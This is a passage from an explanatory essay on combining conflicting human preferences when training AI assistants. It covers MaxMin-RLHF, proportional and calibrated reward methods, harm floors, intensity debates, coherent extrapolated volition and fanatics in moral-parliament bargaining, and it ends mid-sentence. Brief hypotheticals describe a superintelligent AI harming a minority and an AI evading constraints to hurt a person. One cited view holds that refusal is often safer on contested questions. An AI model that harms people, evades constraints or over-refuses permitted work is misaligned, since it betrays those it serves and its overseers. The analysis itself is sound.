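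The larger experiment used Tulu 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of contrasting preferences. GPT-4 simulated 60 annotators for each pair, 30 from each group. After four rounds, the method had sorted them all correctly into the two groups. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original model. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each trained model won, judged by each group's preferences.

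| Preference pair | Group | One reward model, 10:1 data | One reward model, equal data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55.1 | 56.0 | 57.5 |
| 1 | B | 45.1 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | A | 54.0 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| 2 | B | 46.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| 3 | A | 56.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| 3 | B | 45.0 | 52.6 | 55.6 |

Maximin improved B's results by 10 to 15 points over a single reward model trained on ten times as many people from A as from B. But the maximin model appears to have been trained on equal numbers from each group, so the fairer comparison is with the equal-data column, where B's gains are 8.0, 2.0 and 2.9 points. With only 50 prompts, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Most of the 10 to 15 point gain therefore probably comes from balancing the data, which a developer can do without maximin.

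The algorithm also compares the groups' scores directly to find the worst-off group, so it has the same problem of the arbitrary zero. Because training optimizes for the group with the lowest score, annotators can gain by appearing dissatisfied. This is one way to exploit the weakness that Kleine Buening and colleagues found in maximin training.

Group-robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and others proposed in 2024, applies a similar idea within DPO, so it needs no separate reward models. It puts more weight on groups whose comparisons the model fits badly. But poor fit is an imperfect measure of poor outcomes. If the members of a group disagree with each other or answer carelessly, the model will fit their comparisons badly however it is trained, and the group may keep getting extra weight without becoming better off.

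### Giving each answer its share

Ordinary RLHF and Nash learning can both give a narrow majority its favourite answer every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that aims to choose each answer with a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is a fixed fraction. If α were 1, the method would be perfectly proportional.

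Anonymous comparisons don't reveal how many people rank an answer first, but they do set an upper limit. If 40% of people prefer R to P, at most 40% can have R as their favourite. The method therefore finds each answer's worst head-to-head result, u_i, and gives answer i with probability

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example, P's worst result is 60%, and Q's and R's are each 40%. These add up to 140%, so the model gives P 43% of the time and Q and R 29% each. P and Q each get 71% of their fair share, so α is 0.71. R gets 29% although nobody ranks it first, because the comparisons are consistent with a population in which 40% do. With two answers the limits are exact, and in YES OR NO the method gives X 60% of the time and Y 40%.

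The guarantee weakens as the number of possible answers grows. Kim and colleagues prove that with M possible answers, no method based on such comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population. This limit is 0.2 for ten answers, and a language model can give far more than ten.

Misreporting can still benefit a group. If A's members pretend to like R least, R's worst result drops to zero and P's share rises from 43% to 60%. A's utility then rises from 6.29 to 6.4, while B's falls from 5.0 to 4.6. But a group that makes up a fraction w of the population can't raise its favourite's share above (1 + w)/2, however its members answer. For A, that limit is 80%.

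An extra setting moves the method gradually from proportional shares towards always giving the answer whose worst result is least bad. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, but some people's favourites were never recommended, so α was 0. With the most proportional setting, α was 0.49, but the recommendations beat a random film only 60% of the time.

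They also fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters, using comparisons labelled by GPT-4.1. When the groups differed over style, the proportional method raised α from 0.38 under DPO to 0.50, while the win rate against the original model fell from 85% to 84%. When they differed over the level of expertise, α rose from 0.13 to 0.14. GPT-4.1 also sorted the finished answers into groups, which added noise, so these small differences are weak evidence of how the method would do with real users.

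### Reward models that split as people do

The pairwise-calibrated collections of reward functions described earlier are also proportional, but they reproduce the population's split on every pair of answers rather than the share of people who rank each answer first. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) shows how to train them.

The method needs several people's votes on each comparison. It trains one reward model to match the share of votes for each answer, then trains another on the remaining errors, and so on. After adding each model, it readjusts the weights of all the models. Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. An approximately calibrated collection needs a number of models at most proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the developer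 will accept.

Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets, three with human votes and one with scores from other models. They trained eight reward models for each, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two to four of these matched the votes on new prompts better than any single reward model could if it were used only to pick a winner. That is a low bar, because picking the majority's answer every time on a question that splits people 63 to 37 is off by 37 percentage points. A standard reward model also predicts probabilities, which might come closer.

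The members of a collection don't necessarily correspond to real groups. In the example, 60% of people prefer P to R, 60% prefer P to Q, and 60% prefer R to Q. Here are two collections that reproduce all three figures:

| Collection | Rankings and their weights | How often the assistant gives P, R and Q |
|---|---|---|
| The real groups | P, R, Q (60%); Q, R, P (40%) | 60%, 0%, 40% |
| An equally good fit | R, P, Q (40%); P, R, Q (20%); Q, P, R (40%) | 20%, 40%, 40% |

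Both are perfectly calibrated, but they lead to very different behaviour if the assistant picks a reward function at random and gives the answer that function scores highest. Asking people to choose the best of three answers would help to distinguish the two.

Developers may not want to include every view. Halpern and colleagues prove that a collection of reward functions can leave out those that disagree unusually often with the population and still be fairly well calibrated. This could remove malicious or careless annotators, but also a small minority. If 5% of people disagree with everyone else about everything, their reward function disagrees with a randomly chosen person 95% of the time and the majority's does so 5% of the time, so the minority counts as an outlier. Calibration also has no built-in protection against bad answers, since it is meant to reproduce whatever the annotators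 chose. On highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

### A harm floor as extra weight

With a harm floor, the developer doesn't have to reproduce the population's split or give the worst-off group all the weight. The floor takes effect only when someone would otherwise fall below it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that maximising the sum above a floor is equivalent to maximising a sum with different weights. If person n's normal weight is w_n and U_n is their utility, the best policy maximises

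$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\,U_n$$

The extra weight η_n can be positive for people who end up exactly at their floor and is zero for everyone above it.

In the opening example, a floor of 3 for group B adds 0.08 to B's normal weight of 0.40. With A at 0.60 and B at 0.48, P and R both score 6.48, so the weights alone don't determine how often to give each answer. The floor determines this, because B gets exactly 3 only if the assistant gives P 60% of the time. In training, a developer can find the extra weight by raising it whenever B is below the floor and lowering it whenever B is above the floor.

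The extra weight is also the amount by which average utility falls for each unit the floor rises. That amount is 0.08 here, so raising B's utility from 1 to 3 lowers the average from 6.4 to 6.24. The rate stays the same until B's utility reaches 6, where the assistant always gives R. To raise it further, the assistant has to start giving Q, and each unit then lowers the average by 0.35.

Raising the floor moves the result from the sum's choice to maximin's. With a floor of 1 or less, the sum still selects P. With a floor of 6, the highest that both groups can reach, it selects R, as maximin does. A developer can calculate the average utility for several floors in between and look for the point where raising the floor further starts to lower the average sharply.

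Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest several possible floors:

- Nobody does worse than if a coin toss decided each answer.
- Nobody does worse than if the model copied a randomly chosen person on each question.
- Nobody loses more than some percentage, such as 5%, of the most they could have gained.
- Everyone gets at least the maximin level.

These floors apply to a person's total over all questions, so someone can lose badly on one issue if gains elsewhere make up for it. That may be reasonable for matters of taste, but a floor on the total wouldn't protect the minority in YES OR NO from the jokes if they were happy with most other answers. To protect them, the developer would need a separate floor for that issue.

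### Tests on kidneys, food, trolleys and chatbots

Wojtowicz and colleagues compared several rules on four sets of real choices. In the first, people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as how long each had waited. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices between possible recipients of donations. The third consisted of trolley problems from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people which of two groups a self-driving car should spare. The fourth was the Community Alignment dataset mentioned earlier, in which 2,387 annotators compared language-model answers.

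The researchers again used coin tosses as the baseline. They compared the utilitarian rule, pooled RLHF, copying a random person, and the utilitarian rule with harm floors, but not full maximin or Nash welfare.

On the language-model data, copying a random person left some annotators worse off than coin tosses would, as the utilitarian rule and pooled RLHF did. These are people whose preferences run against those of most others, so a model that serves the others well tends to serve them badly. The differences between people grew when the researchers assumed that choices contained less noise. Of these three methods, copying a random person then gave the most equal results in all four datasets. It achieved this at a cost to the total:

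| Decisions | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by copying a random person |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model answers | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donation | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The losses are relative to the utilitarian rule. The margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, so 0.66 means that people typically split 83 to 17. Copying a random person is the proportional rule for questions with two answers. Its loss is largest on the questions where opinion is most evenly divided, which are also the questions where a developer is most likely to want proportionality.

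Harm floors kept everyone above the chosen level by design. They reduced average welfare more as the floor approached the coin-toss level, and a small number of annotators caused most of the loss. When the researchers removed one of these annotators from the data, that person's floor no longer applied and everyone else became better off.

To see how one person can have such a large effect, suppose someone's preferences are the exact reverse of the average. Any average gain from the model then brings this person a proportional loss. If this person must do at least as well as with coin tosses, the average gain can't be above zero, so one such person among 2,387 could wipe out the whole benefit of training. Real annotators are rarely so extreme, but those whose preferences come closest to the reverse of the average have a similar effect.

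Some of the annotators whose participation harms others may not hold the views that the researchers estimated for them. Each person in the language-model data had made only about 57 comparisons, from which the researchers estimated 15 weights. To check the estimates, they split each person's choices into two random halves and used each half to measure how much each person's participation affected each of the others. The two sets of measurements had a correlation of 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for language-model answers and 0.08 for trolley problems. So although a floor can do harm only through the people it holds at the limit, the data may not reliably identify those people.

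Floors for groups are less sensitive to such errors, because they average over many people. But a group can be above its floor while some of its members are far below. Another option is to let people's losses depend on what others gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a "public spirit" constraint, under which person n accepts a loss if

$$(1-\gamma)\times \text{loss to } n \;\le\; \gamma \times \text{gain in average welfare}$$

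Here γ runs from 0, for someone who accepts no loss, to 1, for someone who cares only about the average. In the opening example, if P replaces R, each member of B loses 5 units and the average rises by 0.4. Members of B would accept this only if their γ were at least 0.93. The constraint blocks P if their γ is lower, but it can allow a change that hurts one person a little and helps everyone else a lot. The developer still has to choose γ, just as somebody has to choose the floors.

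### Which rule to use

The choice depends mostly on what the developer can measure and how bad the worst outcome would be.

| Circumstances | Suitable rule | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes are low, and people who lose on one question tend to win on others | Weighted sum | Whether the winner changes under other plausible units |
| Some outcomes would seriously harm a group | Weighted sum with a harm floor for each group | How much average utility each step of protection costs |
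| Avoiding the worst outcome matters more than everything else, and the groups are few and clearly defined | Maximin | Whether a tiny or badly measured group decides the result |
| Nobody can compare the groups' units, but each has a clear fallback that it would accept | Nash welfare | Whether a small change in the fallback changes the winner |
| People can't agree on any comparison of utilities, and varied answers are acceptable, as in story ideas or recommendations | Proportional shares | Whether a compromise would be better for everyone than taking turns |

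For most shared assistants, the weighted sum with group floors is a sensible starting point. Unlike maximin, it lets the developer decide how much protection groups get, and unlike a proportional rule, it can choose a compromise that is nobody's favourite. It needs utilities on a common scale, and the floors need a definition of harm that people outside the company can inspect. If the developer has neither, choosing a formula won't provide them, and it's more honest to use a proportional rule or let users choose for themselves. None of these rules is suitable when people disagree about a fact. An assistant shouldn't give a wrong dosage 40% of the time because 40% of annotators prefer it.

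## When a strongly committed minority should prevail

A weighted sum lets a small group overrule a larger one if its members care enough. Political theorists have long debated whether this is fair. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl asked whether majority rule still makes sense when the minority feels much more strongly than the majority. He took the minority's claim seriously, but doubted that any constitutional rule could reliably act on it. For example, giving every state two seats in the US Senate protects people in small states regardless of how strongly they feel about an issue.

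*The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) begins with two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of the four don't much care, but Mr. Smith does, because he is too tired for bridge. Doing what he prefers seems fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel.

The example is appealing partly because Kendall and Carey go on to assume that the other three don't care which game they play. If so, they lose nothing by giving way. If they would mildly prefer bridge, letting Smith prevail requires someone to judge that his gain outweighs three small losses. His friends can also see that he is tired, and would lose patience if he made the same claim every evening. A developer with thousands of anonymous annotators has neither of these checks on exaggeration.

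Elections already give intense minorities some extra power. Hill (2022), in *Frustrated Majorities*, argues that voters themselves, and not only special interests, can lead politicians to act against the majority. A candidate can be surer of winning votes from people who care intensely about an issue. Suppose 60 voters oppose a policy and 40 support it, but only a tenth of the opponents would change their vote over it, compared with four-fifths of the supporters. Siding with the majority then wins 6 votes and loses 32. In the chapter *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, Hill builds a model that excludes the usual explanations, to show that intensity and competition for votes are enough to produce this result. Kirby Goidel, Nicholas T. Davis and Keith Gaddie, in their review of the book, predict that most readers won't fully accept his conclusions, and leave open whether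 frustrated majorities are a feature of democracy or a flaw.

Winning an election doesn't show that a minority cared enough to deserve its victory. In *The Paradoxical Reason Republicans Win Elections Despite Unpopular Policies*, Drutman describes an example from Rae and Daudt in which three single-issue groups form a pact. Suppose each group is 20% of voters, and the other 80% oppose it on its issue. Together the groups have 60% of the vote, enough to win all three issues. Suppose also that each voter loses 1 unit of utility whenever a sidе they oppose wins an issue. Members then benefit from the pact if winning their own issue is worth more than 2 to each of them, but total utility rises only if it is worth more than 4. If it is worth between 2 and 4, the pact still wins, but voters are worse off overall.

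### How much more the minority has to care

When a developer adds up utilities, a minority prevails if its members care more than M/m times as much as the majority's members, where M is the majority's share of the population and m is the minority's.

| Minority | Majority | Indifferent | How many times as much the minority must care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 6 |
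| 10% | 90% | 0% | 9 |
| 1% | 99% | 0% | 99 |

For very small minorities, the result depends heavily on how accurately the developer measures the majority's mild preference. If 1% of people have a stake of 100 and the rest have a stake of 1, the minority narrowly wins. But if the majority's average stake is really 1.02, the minority should lose. If the rating scale's strongest grade counts only three times as much as its weakest, a minority smaller than a quarter of the group can never prevail over everyone else, however much its members care.

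### The case for counting intensity

Most people feel strongly about something that others hardly mind. Suppose there are ten issues, and each person is in the intense minority on exactly one. On each issue, 10% of people have a stake of 20 on one side, and the other 90% have a stake of 1 on the other. Under majority voting, each person wins nine issues worth 1 each and loses the one worth 20. If the intense minority always prevails, each person wins the issue worth 20 and loses the other nine. As in the earlier trade between two issues, everyone is better off by their own preferences. The argument is weaker if some people are never in the intense minority, or if some feel strongly about all ten issues.

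Counting intensity also protects people from a majority with a mild wish to harm them. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines an AI that acts on the wishes of all humanity and is too powerful for anyone to resist. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. If the AI always picks the option that beats every other in a majority vote, it will hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea rather than risk a civil war, but the AI removes that risk. If the AI instead added up everyone's gains and losses, it would reject the idea, because the victims would lose much more than the majority would gain.

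Random dictatorship also ignores intensity, so it can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' proof, a few strong preferences and many weak ones cancel out, leaving only a small interest that everyone shares.

For example, suppose an assistant's behaviour has two features. Each unit of the contested feature gives 10% of people a utility of 9 and everyone else a utility of −1, so its average value is zero. Each unit of the shared feature gives everyone a utility of 0.01. The squares of the two amounts can add up to at most 1. Average utility is highest, at 0.01, when the assistant provides one unit of the shared feature and none of the contested one. But anyone choosing alone would push the contested feature almost to its limit, the 10% upward and everyone else downward. If a randomly drawn person chooses, the 10% get the opposite of what they want nine times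 out of ten. The assistant also provides an average of only 0.009 units of the shared feature, so average utility falls by 99%.

This pattern didn't appear in the four datasets described earlier. In the kidney and food-donation data, people mostly agreed about which features were good and disagreed about how much each mattered. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss is small when everyone's preferences are close to the average.

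### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligent AI that would take account of commitment as well as numbers. The AI would work out what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the person they wished to be. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, Yudkowsky would say that Fred's "volition" is for box B. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, or "cohere".

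Coherence rises with the number of people who agree, how strongly they feel and how settled their reasoning is. It falls as more people disagree, although opposition counts for less if it is "muddled", meaning self-contradictory. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

Under a simple sum, the 10% would have to care more than six times as much. If muddle halved the weight of the majority's preference, that threshold would fall to three times as much. This is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky gave no formula and described muddle as an ad hoc measure that he expected to replace.

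Arbital's article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* applies the idea to animals. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Animal-rights activists therefore wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals.

### Making it easier to block than to steer

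Yudkowsky wanted it to take less agreement to prevent a narrow set of futures than to steer humanity into one. He gave the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying it.

The asymmetry between vetoes and commands makes sense when there are many options, because a veto rules out only one future, while a command rules out all but one. A mistaken veto therefore usually does less harm than a mistaken command, especially if the command would do something irreversible.

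With only two options, however, blocking one means choosing the other, and the current default decides which group benefits. Suppose that in YES OR NO, an objection to a change counts three times as much as support for it. For every 100 people, the majority's total stake in the jokes is 60, and the minority's total stake in stopping them is 120.

| Current behaviour | Proposed change | Support | Objections, tripled | Result |
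|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to write the jokes | Start writing them | 60 | 360 | Still declines |
| Writes the jokes | Stop writing them | 120 | 180 | Still writes them |

The minority gets its way only if the assistant already declines, although its members care equally either way. So the asymmetry protects people from new harms but makes existing ones harder to remove. It also does little for people who need the assistant to do something extra. The low-income students in the earlier college example would benefit from hearing about the Pell Grant, but a power to block wouldn't make the assistant mention it.

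Many small vetoes can also combine to rule out most of an assistant's possible behaviours. If each of 50 groups blocks an independently chosen 5% of them, only about 8% remain.

Yudkowsky soon added a related worry to the same essay, that these rules would create too much inertia because people would need broad agreement even to replace them. He wrote that "Compromise is itself a meta-rule", and people can hardly get rid of it if they have to compromise on how to do so. He wanted people to have to compromise on ordinary rules but not on the rules for changing them. He still thought the asymmetry might suit a finished society, but he would put it in the AI's starting design only if it didn't get in the way of better rules.

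### Utility monsters and fanatics

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. An annotator can look like a utility monster in the data if intensity has no upper limit, even though no real annotator is one.

Rescaling everyone's utilities removes such monsters but can create others. Cederborg imagines Bob, who gives one option the highest utility and all the others the lowest. After rescaling by variance, the gap between Bob's favourite and everything else is about the square root of the number of options. Someone who likes half the options and dislikes the other half has a gap of 2. With 20 options, Bob's gap is about 4.6, a modest advantage. But with more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options, he could outvote eight billion such people,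 and a superintelligent AI choosing how to arrange the world could easily have that many options. Rescaling by range would give Bob the same gap as everyone else.

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another safeguard, a limit on how much accommodating any one person can lower everyone else's welfare. Suppose 99 people prefer X with a stake of 1 each, and one person prefers Y with a stake of 150. Adding up the stakes favors Y, 150 to 99. But if the other 99 must do at least as well as they would under a coin toss, the developer gets the highest total allowed by tossing the coin. The limit doesn't require anyone to judge the person's motives, but it does little against a group, because when thousands of people each have a small weight, leaving out any one of them hardly changes the total.

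Fanatics are harder to deal with, because their feelings may be sincere and shared. Yudkowsky's preference for unmuddled views could even help them, since a zealot with a single principle has a less muddled view of the religious jokes than someone torn between free speech and courtesy. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would solve this problem. In one of his examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and claims to be protecting others, but a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the idea. Nobody can yet do this extrapolation, so developers can only work with the feelings people have now.

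### Cultivated outrage

If intensity counts, campaigners have a reason to create it. When preferences are summed by intensity, making 10% of people twice as angry has the same effect as recruiting another 10% with the same feelings. Vote budgets and strategyproof rules discourage people from pretending to care, but people angered by a campaign really do care by the time anyone asks them.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar problem in 1981 with the example of Louis, who deliberately acquires a taste for expensive food and wine and is then miserable without them. A society that tries to make everyone equally satisfied has to give Louis extra money, but most people feel that he should pay for his expensive tastes himself. Amartya Sen pointed to the opposite error. People who have long been poor or mistreated may learn to want little, so a measure of how much they mind will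 understate what they lack.

Developers can reduce both errors by asking people what would change in their lives if the decision went the other way. They can also ask again several months later, when a campaign may have faded. These answers won't allow a precise correction, but an objection that disappears once news coverage ends is a weak reason to overrule most users.

### Preferences about how other people live

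Some of the strongest preferences concern other people's behaviour. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, wanted to leave antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice out of the sum. He based utilitarianism on goodwill towards others, and thought goodwill couldn't require anyone to help one person hurt another.

It is hard to decide which preferences are malicious. Someone who wants a rival to lose money may be envious, or may have a fair complaint about how the rival got rich. A comparison between two answers doesn't record the motive, and whoever classifies the preference needs a moral view that the preferences don't supply.

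In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin drew a broader distinction between personal preferences, about what people want for themselves, and external preferences, about what others should get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim vote for the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin thought that including these votes counted the swimmers' interests twice. If others voted against the pool because they despised swimmers, the swimmers' interests would count for less than other people's. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice, since each voter still has one vote, and that ignoring some votes would be the real inequality.

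Excluding external preferences would also exclude kind ones, such as the wish to protect animals in Arbital's example, where the animals can't take part themselves. In YES OR NO, the minority's preference is probably mixed. Its members may dread seeing the jokes and also dislike the idea of strangers enjoying them in private. If half of their stake of 3 is external and the developer leaves that half out, the remaining 1.5 ties the vote, so the result depends on how the developer classifies their feelings.

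### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen showed in 1970 that even a small amount of personal freedom can conflict with what everyone wants. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, then a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

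Suppose Prude and Lewd may each decide whether to read the book. Respecting Prude's choice means the group ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and respecting Lewd's means it ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the ranking is circular. The group must either deny one of them control over his own reading or reject a change that both want.

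One proposed solution is a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book if Lewd doesn't, but enforcing it would mean checking what each of them reads at home. Nozick argued that people should exercise their rights first and the group should then choose among the remaining options, which keeps rights out of the ranking. This protects people's freedom but leaves both Prude and Lewd worse off by their own preferences. Sen suggested that someone who respects other people's freedom may not want their own meddling preferences to count. This is close to Dworkin's proposal, but it lets each person decide whether to exclude their own preferences. Developers who offer personal settings face the same conflict when users care more about each other's settings than about their own.

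### Bargaining with people who want to do harm

Developers could also have groups bargain, so that a minority can concede issues it cares little about in return for the one it cares about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed such a "moral parliament" for a person unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates, who negotiate as if a lottery will decide the vote, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its share of the seats. Yudkowsky adapted the idea to coherent extrapolated volition, with delegates for people instead of theories. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions, because a small minority might win the lottery.

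Cederborg noticed that this gives the most power to whoever wants to do the most harm. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create an outcome 100 times as bad for everyone else as the best outcome is good. If the best outcome is worth 1 to the other 99%, the value to them of letting chance decide is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = 0.99 - 1.00 = -0.01$$

The 99% would rather have nothing, which is worth 0, than risk the draw. The 1% can therefore demand nearly everything in exchange for giving up their plan. They have less power when their aims are less harmful, as the next table shows, assuming that the 99% agree on what is best and that keeping a fraction of everything is worth that fraction of the best outcome.

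| Harm the 1% would do | Value of the draw to everyone else | Most the 1% can demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 100 | −0.01 | Everything |

The problem comes from the fallback, not from counting intensity. Summing everyone's preferences by intensity would count the victims' losses directly and reject the harmful outcome. The problem hardly arises in Bostrom's original use, because moral theories rarely include the goal of frustrating other theories, but some people do want to hurt others.

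In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the argument as "more-than-sufficient reason" not to start from a random dictator. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement the proposal.

Two simple fixes fail. The first is to allow only changes that make nobody worse off, but among billions of people, every option, including doing nothing, harms someone by their own preferences, so none is allowed. The second is to remove the random draw, but then a united majority of 51% can again do whatever it likes to everyone else.

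### Influence over preferences about oneself

Cederborg thinks these failures have a common cause. A group decides which preferences the AI adopts about an ordinary person, whom he calls Steve, and Steve has no meaningful influence over that decision. A clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve could find ways around most constraints. Cederborg therefore wants each person to have meaningful influence over the preferences the AI adopts about them. He considers this necessary but far from sufficient.

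Some readers of his argument think that fanatics are too rare to matter, or that people would give up such wishes after enough reflection. But rarity isn't reassuring, because the calculation multiplies the number of fanatics by the harm they want. A tenth as many fanatics could count just as much if each wanted ten times as much harm. Reflection might work, but nobody has shown that it changes everyone's mind. Developers could exclude fanatics, but then people would fight over who counts as one.

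Cederborg's proposal also has a boundary problem. In YES OR NO, members of the religion could say that the jokes are about them, while the people asking for jokes could say that the decision is about what they may write. If both groups have influence over preferences about themselves, Sen's circle arises again. The proposal works best for clear cases, such as an AI that wants to injure someone, but a sum or a harm floor would usually protect the victim in those cases too.

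### Who decides that an issue has higher stakes

John (2025), in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, is more optimistic about acting on everyone's values together. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. John wants to align it to a process "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", so that outcomes depend on both how many people care and how much. A 51% majority couldn't take everything, and unusual values would keep some place in the future. He also sees this as a hedge against choosing the wrong moral theory, because no single theory would control everything.

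Critics replied that this describes a good result without saying which procedure would produce it. Suppose 1% of people care about the suffering of wild animals, 49% want to spread nature to other planets, and the rest don't mind. Supporters suggest having everyone rate the possible outcomes, then choosing by Nash welfare. The result might be to spread nature without animals that can suffer, since the 49% want nature rather than suffering. But Nash welfare gives extra power to anyone content with the fallback. If the fallback is that humanity has no future, people who would welcome that can demand almost anything.

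The 1% may also believe that their issue matters a million times more than anything else on the list. They can't express this on a ten-point scale, but an unlimited scale would let whoever holds the most extreme theory decide everything. If everyone gets the same budget instead, one person can give a favourite hobby as much weight as another can give a possible moral catastrophe.

The 1% are making two claims. The first is that they care a great deal, which a developer can try to measure and give some weight. The second is that enormous numbers of animals suffer and that this matters. The truth of the second claim doesn't depend on how strongly anyone feels, so the 1% should try to persuade other people with evidence and argument. A developer who gives their votes more weight because the argument seems convincing is making their own moral judgement, and should say so publicly. Refusing the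 extra weight is also a judgement, because it treats the stakes as no higher than the majority thinks they are.

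## Checking whether each group can accept the result

An assistant can follow its aggregation rule exactly and still produce a result that some group can't live with. An outcome is optimal if it is the best available by a stated rule. It is acceptable if every group could live with it, or has good reason to accept it despite wanting something else. In the earlier choice between answers P, R and Q, P has the highest weighted sum, and is worth 10 to group A and 1 to group B. If each group could live only with an answer worth at least 5, P is optimal but unacceptable. R is worth 6 to each group, so it is acceptable even though its weighted sum is lower.

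Choosing a different rule doesn't guarantee that every group will accept the result. If FRANKNESS users are satisfied only within 1 point of their favourite, no single setting satisfies both groups, whichever rule picks it. In other cases many outcomes are acceptable, and the developer still needs a rule to choose one. People can also exaggerate what they can't live with. For example, if B insisted on at least 7, R would fail too. A developer therefore has to measure how people actually fare as well as ask them what their limits are.

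### Four checks on the trained assistant

These measurements should use new answers, new prompts and new people because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a learned preference model has to generalise to all three.

Suppose R is a long answer that sets out both sides, and 10% of each group read English as a second language. These readers value R at 1.5 and everyone else values it at 6.5, so each group's average is still 6. Before training, the model gave P, R and Q equally often.

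| Check | Assistant always gives P | Assistant always gives R |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction by group | A 10, B 1 | A 6, B 6 |
| Loss against the group's own best model | A 0, B 9 | A 4, B 4 |
| Share of people worse off than before training | 40% | 10% |
| Satisfaction by first language | English 6.4, other 6.4 | English 6.5, other 1.5 |

Satisfaction is the average utility of a group's members under the trained model π:

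$$S_g(\pi) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} u_i(\pi)$$

Here n_g is the number of people in group g. A developer might measure u_i by having person i rate the assistant's answers. The average hides members who fare badly, like the second-language readers under R. It also doesn't separate real dissatisfaction from a habit of giving low ratings. Small samples add error. If 50 people from a group judge the assistant and about half find it acceptable, the margin of error is 14 percentage points.

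A low score might mean that the model serves the group badly, or only that the task is hard. Comparing the shared model with π*_g, a model trained on that group's feedback alone, helps to separate the two:

$$L_g = S_g(\pi^*_g) - S_g(\pi)$$

In the example, no policy can keep both groups' losses below 4, so R does as well as possible by this measure. The check can miss a neglected group that supplied little data, because its own model will also be poor and its loss will look small. It can also raise a false alarm, because a group that wants to hurt others will show a large loss that nobody should try to reduce.

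The third check counts individuals who did better under the untrained model, π₀:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[u_i(\pi) < u_i(\pi_0)\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. With R, the second-language readers fall from an average of about 4.2 to 1.5, a drop the group averages don't show. But H counts a trivial loss the same as a serious one. It is also easy to pass, since untrained models often ramble instead of answering, and people may prefer the trained model even if it handles contested topics worse. Restricting the comparison to contested topics helps. Noise matters too, because if the two models were identical and each person judged ten pairs of answers at random, about 38% would prefer the old model in at least six.

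Finally, the developer should divide the same people in other ways and look for the lowest score:

$$\min_{D}\;\min_{g \in D} S_g(\pi)$$

D ranges over the divisions, such as by language, age or opinion cluster. Dividing by first language reveals the problem with R but makes P look perfectly even, although P leaves everyone in B with 1. No single division is therefore enough. The check can find only groups whose characteristics the developer recorded. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The developer should confirm any suspicious result with new participants.

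### Demanding agreement from every group in Polis

Some deployed systems build group acceptance into the selection itself. Polis, the open-source consultation platform mentioned earlier, is known for its use in Taiwan's debate about regulating Uber. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and the software groups people with similar votes. It can then score each statement s by group-informed consensus, the product of the groups' estimated agreement rates:

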